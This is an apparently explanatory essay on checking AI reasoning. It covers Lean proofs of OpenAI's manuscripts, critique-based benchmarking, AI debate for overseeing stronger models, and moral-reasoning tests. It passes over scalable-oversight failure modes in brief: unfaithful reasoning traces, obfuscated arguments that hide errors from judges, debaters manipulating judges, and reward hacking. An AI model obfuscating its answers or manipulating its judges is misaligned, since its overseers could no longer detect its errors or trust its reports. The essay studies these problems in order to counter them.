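A tester with access to the raw trace could change a step and let the model continue, to see whether that step affects the answer. In the dosing example, she could change 400 mg to 300 mg. If the model still recommended two tablets, it might have ignored the line, or it might have corrected the error without showing the correction in the trace. She would need to try many different kinds of changes to tell which had happened.

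How much faithfulness matters depends on what the trace is for. A bank that wants to predict how a model will treat the next loan applicant needs to know what led to the model's last decision. A mathematician can verify a theorem by checking a complete proof, regardless of how the model found the proof.

### Formal proof

A *proof checker*, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A person or an AI system writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's precise language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Any fault in those rules would be unrelated to what a language model learned from text, so Lean is about as independent a standard for the steps as possible. It works just as well on proofs that no human can follow.

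Authors can also leave gaps in a Lean proof by marking them with the word "sorry". In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files had no such gaps. A month later Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

Lean can't check whether a theorem expresses what people meant. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can take an account below zero. A programmer represents the balance and the withdrawal as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and states that the balance minus the withdrawal is never negative. Lean accepts a one-line proof, because it defines subtraction for natural numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0. The proof is valid, but the bank's software may still let a customer with $3 withdraw $5. Somebody has to compare the formal statement,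 and the definitions it uses, with what the bank wanted proved.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, most of them by a fixed procedure. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

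About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and said that some results without a formal proof might contain errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI promised to make fixes quickly and keep earlier versions public.

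A sign error that came to light within a day invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

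Most of the mathematicians who have commented expect more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks most of the results will be correct or fixable, but some proofs will contain mistakes, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. The manuscripts were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 372 results are wrong.

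In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after feedback from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

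The model left thousands of problems unsolved, and readers of the informal proofs need to know how many attempts failed and how OpenAI chose what to publish. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If OpenAI's review missed 2% of the wrong proofs, it would have published 74 of them, about a fifth of all the proofs it published. Lean would reject each of the 74 unless its formal statement was wrong. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the unsolved problems. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted before the October release, recommends that AI companies publish Lean proofs and explain how they selected the problems.

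Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI junk, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw cited other researchers better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. The mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, which the model called "a serious hallucination". That is weak evidence against the proof, since we don't know how often the model rejects correct proofs.

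With a formal proof, people can know that a result is true before they understand why. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for many years, found much of the text unclear.

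### Whether the formal statement matches

Even for the results with Lean proofs, somebody has to check that the formal statements match the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this. The check should take much less work than checking the proofs, because a reader can skip the steps. But it requires a specialist, and a mistake in one definition can change what the theorem means.

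Two of OpenAI's other results show what such checks can find. In September 2026 the company published a paper with a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but Lean hasn't checked the proof that mathematicians read in the paper.

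The second result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory has a sound mathematical basis, which is the first half of a famous problem. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They also said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists sensibly left the steps to Lean and judged for themselves whether the statement was the right one, which no program could settle for them.

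Formal proof checking works in mathematics because mathematicians have already agreed quite precisely on what a solution must show. Outside mathematics, it is often much harder to agree on a formal statement. Suppose a contract requires "reasonable notice" before a landlord raises the rent. To prove formally that a landlord broke this requirement, someone must first translate "reasonable" into something exact, such as 30 days. A program can then prove that 21 days' notice was too short, but the landlord's lawyer can still argue that 21 days was reasonable.

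## Accepting answers that survive criticism

People can't turn most arguments into formal proofs, but they can often show that an argument is wrong. Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are prime. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that the next one, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417. Finding that factor was hard, but anyone can check the multiplication.

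One failure refuted Fermat's claim despite five successes. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry, arguing in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that no number of observations can prove a general law but a single genuine counterexample refutes it. He concluded that a scientific statement must be one that a test could show to be false, and that scientists may keep a theory for as long as it survives serious attempts to refute it.

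An experimental refutation is easier to dispute than an arithmetical one. When other physicists failed to detect the gravitational waves Weber had reported, he could blame their detectors. Fermat's claim that 2^32 + 1 is prime had no such defense, because anyone can check that 641 divides it. Still, a tester who can't prove a model's answer right could accept it until someone shows it is wrong, provided someone competent has tried.

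### Claims that nobody can refute

In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that many reports of AI systems reasoning like scientists fail Popper's test that a scientific claim must be refutable. Developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check whether a "new" discovery was already in it, perhaps in another language. They also update their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Most reports leave out the full conversation with the model, so readers can't tell how much the scientists contributed through their prompts. The reports also seldom list failed attempts or estimate what the same researchers could have done without the model.

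His remedy is to publish the training method, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model itself and every transcript. If someone claims that AI made a team more efficient, he also wants a list of who worked on the project, how much effort each person put in and what resources they used.

These objections apply more to claims about how a model reached a result than to the result itself. If a company announces that its model proved a theorem without help, a mathematician can refute the theorem with a counterexample without knowing anything about the model. Somebody could also refute a claim that the result is new by finding it in an older paper. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of novelty while the training data is secret. Outsiders also can't repeat the work behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, because the company has not released the model that wrote them.

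Competing companies are unlikely to publish everything Mossel asks for. They could more easily make some of their claims refutable by freezing a copy of the model, letting outsiders test it on problems written after its training ended, and recording every attempt. If a company claimed a 60% success rate and the model solved 5 of 100 new problems, outsiders would have refuted the claim without seeing any training data.

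### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, apply the same idea to individual answers. They expect that people will become unable to write hard enough questions for the best models or to check the answers. In their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, models write the questions and criticise one another. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a witness of error that a checker with limited time can confirm. It works like this:

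1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model looks for faults in both. If one of them shows that the question is badly posed or the author's answer is wrong, the testers drop the question.
3. The other models answer the question. A model that gives up loses.
4. The author accepts each answer or criticises it. A critique must point to something specific, such as a counterexample, an algebra mistake or a contradiction between two lines.
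5. The critic and the answerer debate the point for up to five turns each.
6. Judge models that had no part in the dispute vote on the critique. If they are unanimous, their verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides, looking at the disputed claim, the witness and the debate but not trying to certify the whole answer.

Step 2 stops a model from winning with questions that nobody could answer. A critic can also win by showing that an answer leaves out so much that nobody could check it in a reasonable time. Otherwise, a model could protect a wrong answer by making it unreadable. This rule also makes correct but obscure answers lose.

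In one published case, an answer about operators, which are roughly infinite matrices, misnamed a measure of their size. It gave the square root of a sum of squares but called it the "trace norm", which is a plain sum. (For the numbers 3 and 4, the first is 5 and the second is 7.) The critic pointed to the line, and the answerer admitted the mistake. Five judge models upheld the critique, but the sixth, GPT-3.5, ruled for the answerer because the answerer had admitted the mistake. The case therefore went to a person, who needed to know what a trace norm is but did not have to check the rest of the answer.

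The testers then turn wins and losses into ratings, much as chess federations do, with the question as the opponent:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

Here s is the strength of the answering model and d is the difficulty of the question. The difficulty is the general level of the question's author plus an adjustment for that question. An answer has a 50% chance of surviving if s equals d, 73% if s is one unit higher, and 88% if s is two units higher. The testers estimate s and both parts of d from the results, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard.

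When an answer survives criticism, either the question was easy or the critic missed an error. The results don't show which, so Marro and colleagues give each question author a single score that covers both writing hard questions and spotting mistakes. Missed errors also raise the ratings of the answering models, and weak models gain most because they make more errors.

### The trial with eight models

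Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question per area in 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models attempted each of the resulting 352 questions, making 2,464 attempts. The first round of criticism left 271 questions and 1,897 attempts. The four strongest models produced a sound question in every area, while GPT-3.5 produced one in only 8 of the 44, even with up to five tries per area. About 65% of the remaining attempts ended with an answer that survived criticism.

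People spent about 90 hours on 186 disputed claims, including some from preliminary experiments, or roughly half an hour per claim. That is little time compared with the days of expert work that a single research-level problem can take. But only 44 of those claims were critiques of answers in the main trial. Judge models settled more than 90% of such disputes by themselves, so a mistake that all the judges made would never have reached a person.

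The ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores in three mathematics competitions, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same order. Separating strong models from weak ones could explain most of this correlation, because four of the models scored above 80% in every competition and the other four below 30%. A rating that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each at random would still have an average correlation of 0.76.

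Marro and colleagues also had each model replace the people as final judge, to test whether a weak model can judge stronger ones. The rankings barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.98. But people had decided so few of the 1,897 results that even bad judgments could have had little effect on the rankings.

A further test provides only weak evidence that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, agreed with 95% of its critiques. However, the scores published with these figures imply that nearly all the agreement was on the same verdict. A critic that always gave that verdict would have done about as well, so we can learn little from the test about how many errors GPT-3.5 would miss.

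### When surviving answers contradict each other

Marro and colleagues also checked the unrefuted answers for consistency. Of 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question, 160 (4.23%) were incompatible. They used GPT-5.4 rather than human judges to determine which pairs conflicted.

The 4.23% is the share of pairs of surviving answers that conflict, which can be higher or lower than the share of answers that are wrong. If one of five answers to a question is wrong and conflicts with the other four, 4 of the 10 pairs conflict, although only 20% of the answers are wrong. If all five contain the same mistake, no pairs conflict, although every answer is wrong. If mistakes were rare and unrelated, 4.23% would correspond to about 2% of answers being wrong, but shared mistakes could make the real figure much higher.

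GPT-3.5 was involved in 11% of the pairs but 41% of the conflicts. Its answers conflicted with GPT-5.2's on 9 of 62 questions, while GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale did not conflict on any of 265. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as models improve. It could also mean that the strong models share more of their mistakes.

In this design, every other model checks the author's own answer, but only the author checks the other models' answers, so an error in one of those survives whenever the author misses it. Having all the models criticise every answer would be a stricter test but would take more computation.

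### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar use of criticism to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *AI debate*, two systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides which one won. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and can narrow the dispute until it is small enough for the judge to assess.

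Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces through the function, and the reviewer objects to the step where the program calls a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number.

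The case for debate comes partly from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose a judge wants to know whether White can force a win from some position in a board game. He can't examine every possible continuation, but if two perfect players finish the game, he only has to watch that one game. Similarly, Irving and his colleagues proved that with two ideal debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

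### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which allows the *obfuscated arguments problem* that Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. He divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. His opponent can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so both of them know that at least one of his claims about the ranges is false. But to say which one, she would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast enough way to do that.

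In this example she could show the judge the quick test instead. Other long arguments may have no such shortcut, and the problem arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments with human debaters. One solution, called doubly-efficient debate, requires debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This gives up much of the benefit of debate, which was that nobody had to produce or examine more than a small part of the argument.

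Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. If she thinks one of the 100 ranges contains a factor but has no idea which, she gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. The first debater must then pick a claim and say whether her estimate is too high or too low, and his reward depends on how far off she was. He can't find the factor either, so he will nearly always pick a true claim. Her estimate for that claim is off by only one percentage point, so he gains almost nothing.

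Some correct arguments also lose under these rules. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps to hold, each step can have a 99% chance of being correct even when there is certainly an error somewhere. An honest debater therefore has to find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

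*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much stability matters. Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion, and therefore that most do. If most do not, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the debater's 66 claims are false. An opponent who checks one at random has about a 26% chance of finding a false one. If the debater claims only 50 supporting studies, a single false claim is enough to mislead the judge, and a random check has a 2% chance of finding it. If the argument is a chain of 99 steps that must all hold, a random check has about a 1% chance of finding a single false step.

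These chances multiply when each claim rests on further claims. With a one in four chance at each of three levels, one debate in 64 ends at a false claim on average, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching the error. If every claim at each level rests on 99 others that must all be true, the same 95% chance takes about 2.9 million debates.

Their rules let the opponent win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, she picks a claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each claim matters. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can do much better if the debaters can learn what humans would judge only by asking them. This limit applies to the worst case, whereas someone who understands an argument usually has some idea where to look. It also assumes that the judge is right about the small claim at the end.

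### Human and AI judges

In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped much less when the judge had the same information.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people who started with a belief about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

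The rise is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that debate leads people to the truth. The percentages suggest there were 92 judges. With a group that size, the final 57.6% is compatible with a true figure from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started below 50%, so judges who chose again at random would have improved on average. Combining the judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave a better result of 65.3%.

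Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also let panels of seven AI judges discuss the case after the debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the panel included different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had more favourable results for AI judges. Models given the backgrounds and beliefs of real people judged debates about COVID-19 correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

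A critic may be useful only if it can detect errors the judge would miss. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model answer coding and logic problems, a second criticise the answers and a weaker one judge them. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without verifying it.

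Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. One critique gave nearly all of this benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five combinations. But it suggests measuring whether a critic beats the judge on problems with known answers before relying on that critic.

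### How much survival is worth

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and its critics never refute a right answer. If they catch 80% of the 300 wrong answers, 760 answers survive and 92% of those are right. If they catch only 20%, 940 survive and 74% are right. A tester who sees only that 940 answers survived can't distinguish the second case from a model that is right 94% of the time and has perfect critics. She needs to know how often the critics miss errors, which she could estimate by planting errors, as Huang and colleagues did with their hidden claims.

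The rate she measures on easy errors may be too optimistic for hard ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judge models were wrong answers they accepted. Using more judges helps little if their errors are correlated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 mistakes that one judge model made with high confidence. The middle verdict of three language models repeated 82 of them, although some of these could be errors in the answer key.

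A solution can also survive criticism because it contains no error, even though it avoids the reasoning the test was meant to measure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. A model can do this without error on a problem meant to test mathematical analysis, so a critic looking for a false step will find none. The judge models in that study also tended to miss such shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves.

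An answer that survives criticism has only survived the critics who have tried so far. Fermat's claim that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime lasted for nearly a century before Euler found that 641 divides one of them. Marro and colleagues count this dependence on critics as an advantage, because testers can bring in stronger critics later and update the ratings without writing new questions. Anyone who relies on an answer in the meantime should know which critics it survived and how much time they had.

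The method works best where a wrong answer contains a fault that somebody can point to. A dry day doesn't refute a model's forecast of a 70% chance of rain. A biography can get every fact right and still mislead by spending three chapters on a minor scandal, and its defender can justify each page separately. In such cases a judge has to rely on an overall impression, which a skilled debater can exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate made models less likely to earn high marks without doing the task well. But its authors expect debaters to learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrict them, and warn that results may differ where correctness is ambiguous or depends on values.

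Suppose a patient with an inherited disease forbids his doctor to warn his sister, and the doctor asks a model whether to tell her anyway. If the model is wrong about how the disease is inherited, a critic can show the error. If the model has its facts right but gives more weight to the patient's privacy than the critic would, the critic can object, but has no proof of error comparable to the factor 641, which showed that 2^32 + 1 is not prime.

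## Reasoning about ethics and philosophy

If a patient forbids his doctor to warn his sister, the doctor can't tell from the outcome whether she decided well. She might tell the sister, who is glad to know, and the patient might never trust a doctor again. Ethicists who agree on these effects can still disagree about whether the doctor should have told the sister. Anyone testing whether a model reasons well about the case must therefore first decide what would count as success.

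### Three views of what a test aims at

A *moral realist* thinks the question has a correct answer whatever anybody believes, just as the 600-page proof is valid or invalid even if nobody can follow it. On this view, validation means estimating how often the model is right, as it does elsewhere, but the tester has very poor ways of doing so.

An *anti-realist* thinks there is no such answer. On one version of this view, someone who says the doctor ought to tell the sister is expressing an attitude rather than describing a fact. A tester can still check whether the model gets the ordinary facts right, applies its standards evenly and helps people see what their commitments imply.

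A *constructivist* thinks that correct answers exist but that a procedure of reasoning determines them. For example, the right rule might be the one people would agree on if they were well informed and did not know whether they would be the patient or the sister. The tester then checks whether the model's reasoning follows that procedure, or at least predicts its result.

All three views count it as a fault when a model changes its verdict for an irrelevant reason. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a finding that incidental emotional details can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The views differ more when two models have the facts right, are consistent and still give different verdicts about the sister. The realist says that one of them is wrong. The constructivist says so only if the procedure leads to a single answer,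 and the anti-realist may say there is no error left to find.

### Reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman described a way to make progress without settling this dispute. According to the entry *Reflective Equilibrium* on Encyclopedia.com, he argued in 1955 that we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. Suppose somebody reasons that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it has rained. A rule that allowed this inference would also let us conclude that it had rained when a burst pipe had made the street wet, so we reject both the rule and the inference.

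John Rawls applied the method to ethics and named it *reflective equilibrium*. It starts from *considered judgements*, which people make when they are informed, calm and have nothing to gain. They then adjust principles and judgements to each other until they agree. The doctor might go through it like this:

1. She is sure that she must not tell an employer about a patient's depression, and equally sure that she may warn a woman whom a patient plans to kill. She is unsure about the sister.
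2. She tries the principle that doctors never reveal a secret without consent. It would forbid the warning, so she drops it.
3. She tries revealing secrets whenever that does more good than harm. This could let her tell the employer if enough colleagues would benefit slightly, so she drops that too.
4. She tries revealing secrets only to prevent serious illness or injury. This fits both of her firm judgements and tells her to warn the sister if the disease is treatable.
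5. If the disease is incurable, the principle tells her to keep quiet. But she finds that she would still want to tell the sister, who is deciding whether to have children. She must change either the principle or the judgement.
6. She looks for other arguments and evidence. If many patients would avoid genetic tests once doctors could tell relatives, fewer relatives might be warned overall, which favours the narrow principle.

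A process that stops after resolving a few conflicts reaches only a *narrow* equilibrium. Rawls preferred a *wide* one, which also considers rival principles and theories from other fields. Norman Daniels added that these theories need some independent support. If the doctor's only reason for thinking that genetic information belongs to the whole family is that the sister should be told, the theory gives no extra support to that judgement.

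Critics object that the method can't repair bad starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports that Richard Brandt saw no reason to think that confidence in a moral belief makes it credible. Somebody who firmly believed that killing at random is a duty could bring the rest of his views into line with it. Defenders reply that wide reflection exposes most such beliefs to strong counterarguments, and that anyone who excluded them beforehand would be assuming the answers. This reply is fair for people who hold many other, better beliefs, but the method, like coherentism, can't guarantee that anyone does.

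The process can also end in several places. Take these three claims:

- A doctor may break a confidence only to prevent serious illness or injury.
- Telling the sister about an incurable disease would prevent neither.
- The doctor may tell the sister about it.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. The doctor could widen the exception to cover decisions about having children, or she could keep quiet. She could also reject the second claim, because the sister might avoid passing the disease on. Each choice gives her a stable set of views. Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon advises finding the step at which two people diverged and asking who chose better there. If neither chose badly, he is willing to call both views justified, but a hospital still has to choose one rule.

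The order in which people consider cases may determine what they conclude. One study found that professional philosophers' judgements depended on the order and framing of cases, and that expertise did not reduce the effect. A tester can examine this more thoroughly in a model than in a person by running the model a thousand times with the cases in different orders. If it reaches the same conclusion in 990 runs, its view is stable but could still be wrong.

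*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the training of language models to this method. Developers have a model criticise and revise its answers using written principles, and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave serve as the difficult cases. The comparison is useful, but Daniels's requirement still applies. If the same principles guide both the answers and the criticism, their eventual agreement shows that the training worked but gives little further support to the principles.

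### Who writes the marking scheme

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing tests for mostly checking whether a model's moral judgements match people's. *MoReBench* (2025) tries to grade the reasoning instead. It has 1,000 dilemmas, and 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for grading the answers. One criterion might be that the answer considers a particular person's interests. Each criterion has a weight, from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential, and an AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets.

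On average, the models' reasoning traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives lower averages.) Scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict the results.

Most of the experts' disagreement is lost before anyone sees a score. A second expert edits each set of criteria, which leaves one marking scheme per dilemma and no record of what the two disputed. To test the AI judge, two experts graded the same answers, and the researchers picked one of the two grades at random as the correct label. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) averages two experts' marks, counting "yes" as 1, "a bit" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, so one "yes" and one "no" give the same 0.5 as two marks of "a bit". Publishing both marks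 would let readers distinguish a mediocre answer from a disputed one.

*MoReBench* also tested whether its criteria favour one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two groups of arguments had similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. These averages can't rule out bias within individual cases, because the researchers assigned the first group's conclusions at random. Even if each set of criteria strongly favoured its writer's own conclusion, each group would be on the favoured side about half the time, and the averages would still be nearly equal. A better test would compare the two scores within each case and record which conclusion the person who wrote the criteria preferred.

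Zhu and Lazar think *MoReBench* underrates the models. They asked models to write criteria themselves, and the best ones covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed. They also had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite human criteria that were too specific by *MoReBench*'s own rules, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the rewrites. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

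Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow, since a few required particular wording or several things at once. But AI models chose the changes, and a more general criterion is usually easier to meet. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so either small models reason about ethics almost as well as large ones or the new criteria mostly reward mentioning the right topics. *MoReBench* already contains arguments that experts wrote at low, medium and high quality. Scoring those arguments with the new criteria would show whether the rewrite made the test worse at distinguishing them.

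Zhu and Lazar add that nobody can interpret a model's score without knowing how people would score. The experts' good arguments, which scored 0.53 to 0.55, offer a rough idea. The formula in *MoReBench* runs from −1 to 1, but the text describes a scale from 0 to 100, so those scores could mean about 54 or about 77 out of 100. Neither would put the experts far ahead of the models' original 70.9, although the experts wrote only about 500 words per case.

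### Arguments that sound good

People who rate moral arguments may be responding to how they are written. In *MORABLES* (2025), people rated morals that models had drawn from fables. When all the morals were correct and meant much the same, people preferred the longer, more discursive ones. The researchers suspect the raters compared the answers with one another, despite instructions to judge each one separately. Zhu and Lazar also cite a study in which a model rivalled an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise.

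Length also affects the scores AI judges give. On *MoReBench*, the largest model in a family never scored highest for its reasoning trace, perhaps because smaller models write out more steps and so meet more criteria. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families they compared.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in training a model on such ratings. The model wrote competing arguments from an assigned ethical theory, judged them in pairs and earned rewards for the winners. A separate program confirmed that the duties in each dilemma conflicted, so the model could not win with an easy compromise. The paper concludes that training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgement. The model rated arguments much as human annotators did, so human judges would probably not have solved the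 problem.

Raters may care about the reasoning in an argument as well as its style. To separate the two, a tester could have an editor write a polished and a clumsy version of both a good argument and a bad one. If raters prefer the polished bad argument to the clumsy good one, their preferences are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning.

### Choosing between an ethicist and a model

Suppose the doctor asks a hospital ethicist and a language model about the sister, and they disagree. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts, and lists five kinds of evidence.

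The doctor can start with *their arguments*. Laypeople often can't judge an expert's premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this difference is some evidence of expertise, though he warns that a quick and smooth reply may reflect only practice in debating. The warning matters more with a language model, which can reply fluently to almost anything. The doctor could ask it to defend the opposite view. If it does that equally well, she can learn little from its success in the first debate. It is easier for her to judge the premises directly than it would be in physics, because many of them concern things she understands, such as what patients expect from her.

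*Agreement from other experts* helps only if they are at least partly independent, as with the witnesses who named Ruth. Ten models that learned from similar text may not be independent, and the ethicist's colleagues may not be either if they all trained under the same professor. An anti-realist also can't apply Goldman's condition for independence to a moral claim, because it requires a second expert to be more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

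Goldman's third kind of evidence is *appraisal by people who can judge expertise*, including formal qualifications. The ethicist has a degree and an academic post, while the model has test scores, such as those from *MoReBench*. Those scores are weaker evidence than they appear. A 2026 paper in Nature argues that current tests do not prove that models are morally competent, according to UAB, the American university where one of the authors works.

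The doctor may learn more about the model's *interests and biases* than about the ethicist's. Goldman cites a review of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model's developer has commercial interests too, and may have trained it to please whoever is asking. But the doctor can ask the model the question in separate sessions, once as the patient and once as the sister, and see whether it sides with each of them. This test wouldn't work on the ethicist, who would remember the first conversation.

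Goldman thinks *past track records* may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether she was right. No later observation will settle the doctor's question in this way. The doctor can check how often each adviser correctly predicted what patients and relatives would do, which is useful for the factual part of the advice. But that record doesn't show whether the ethicist or the model weighs privacy against warning correctly.

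Goldman also distinguishes knowing the answers in a field from knowing its evidence and arguments and what its leading figures think of them. The doctor can check the second kind of knowledge by looking up whether philosophers hold the views the model attributes to them. A model that passes such checks is a good guide to the debate, even if nobody can tell whether its own conclusion is right.

### Legitimacy instead of correctness

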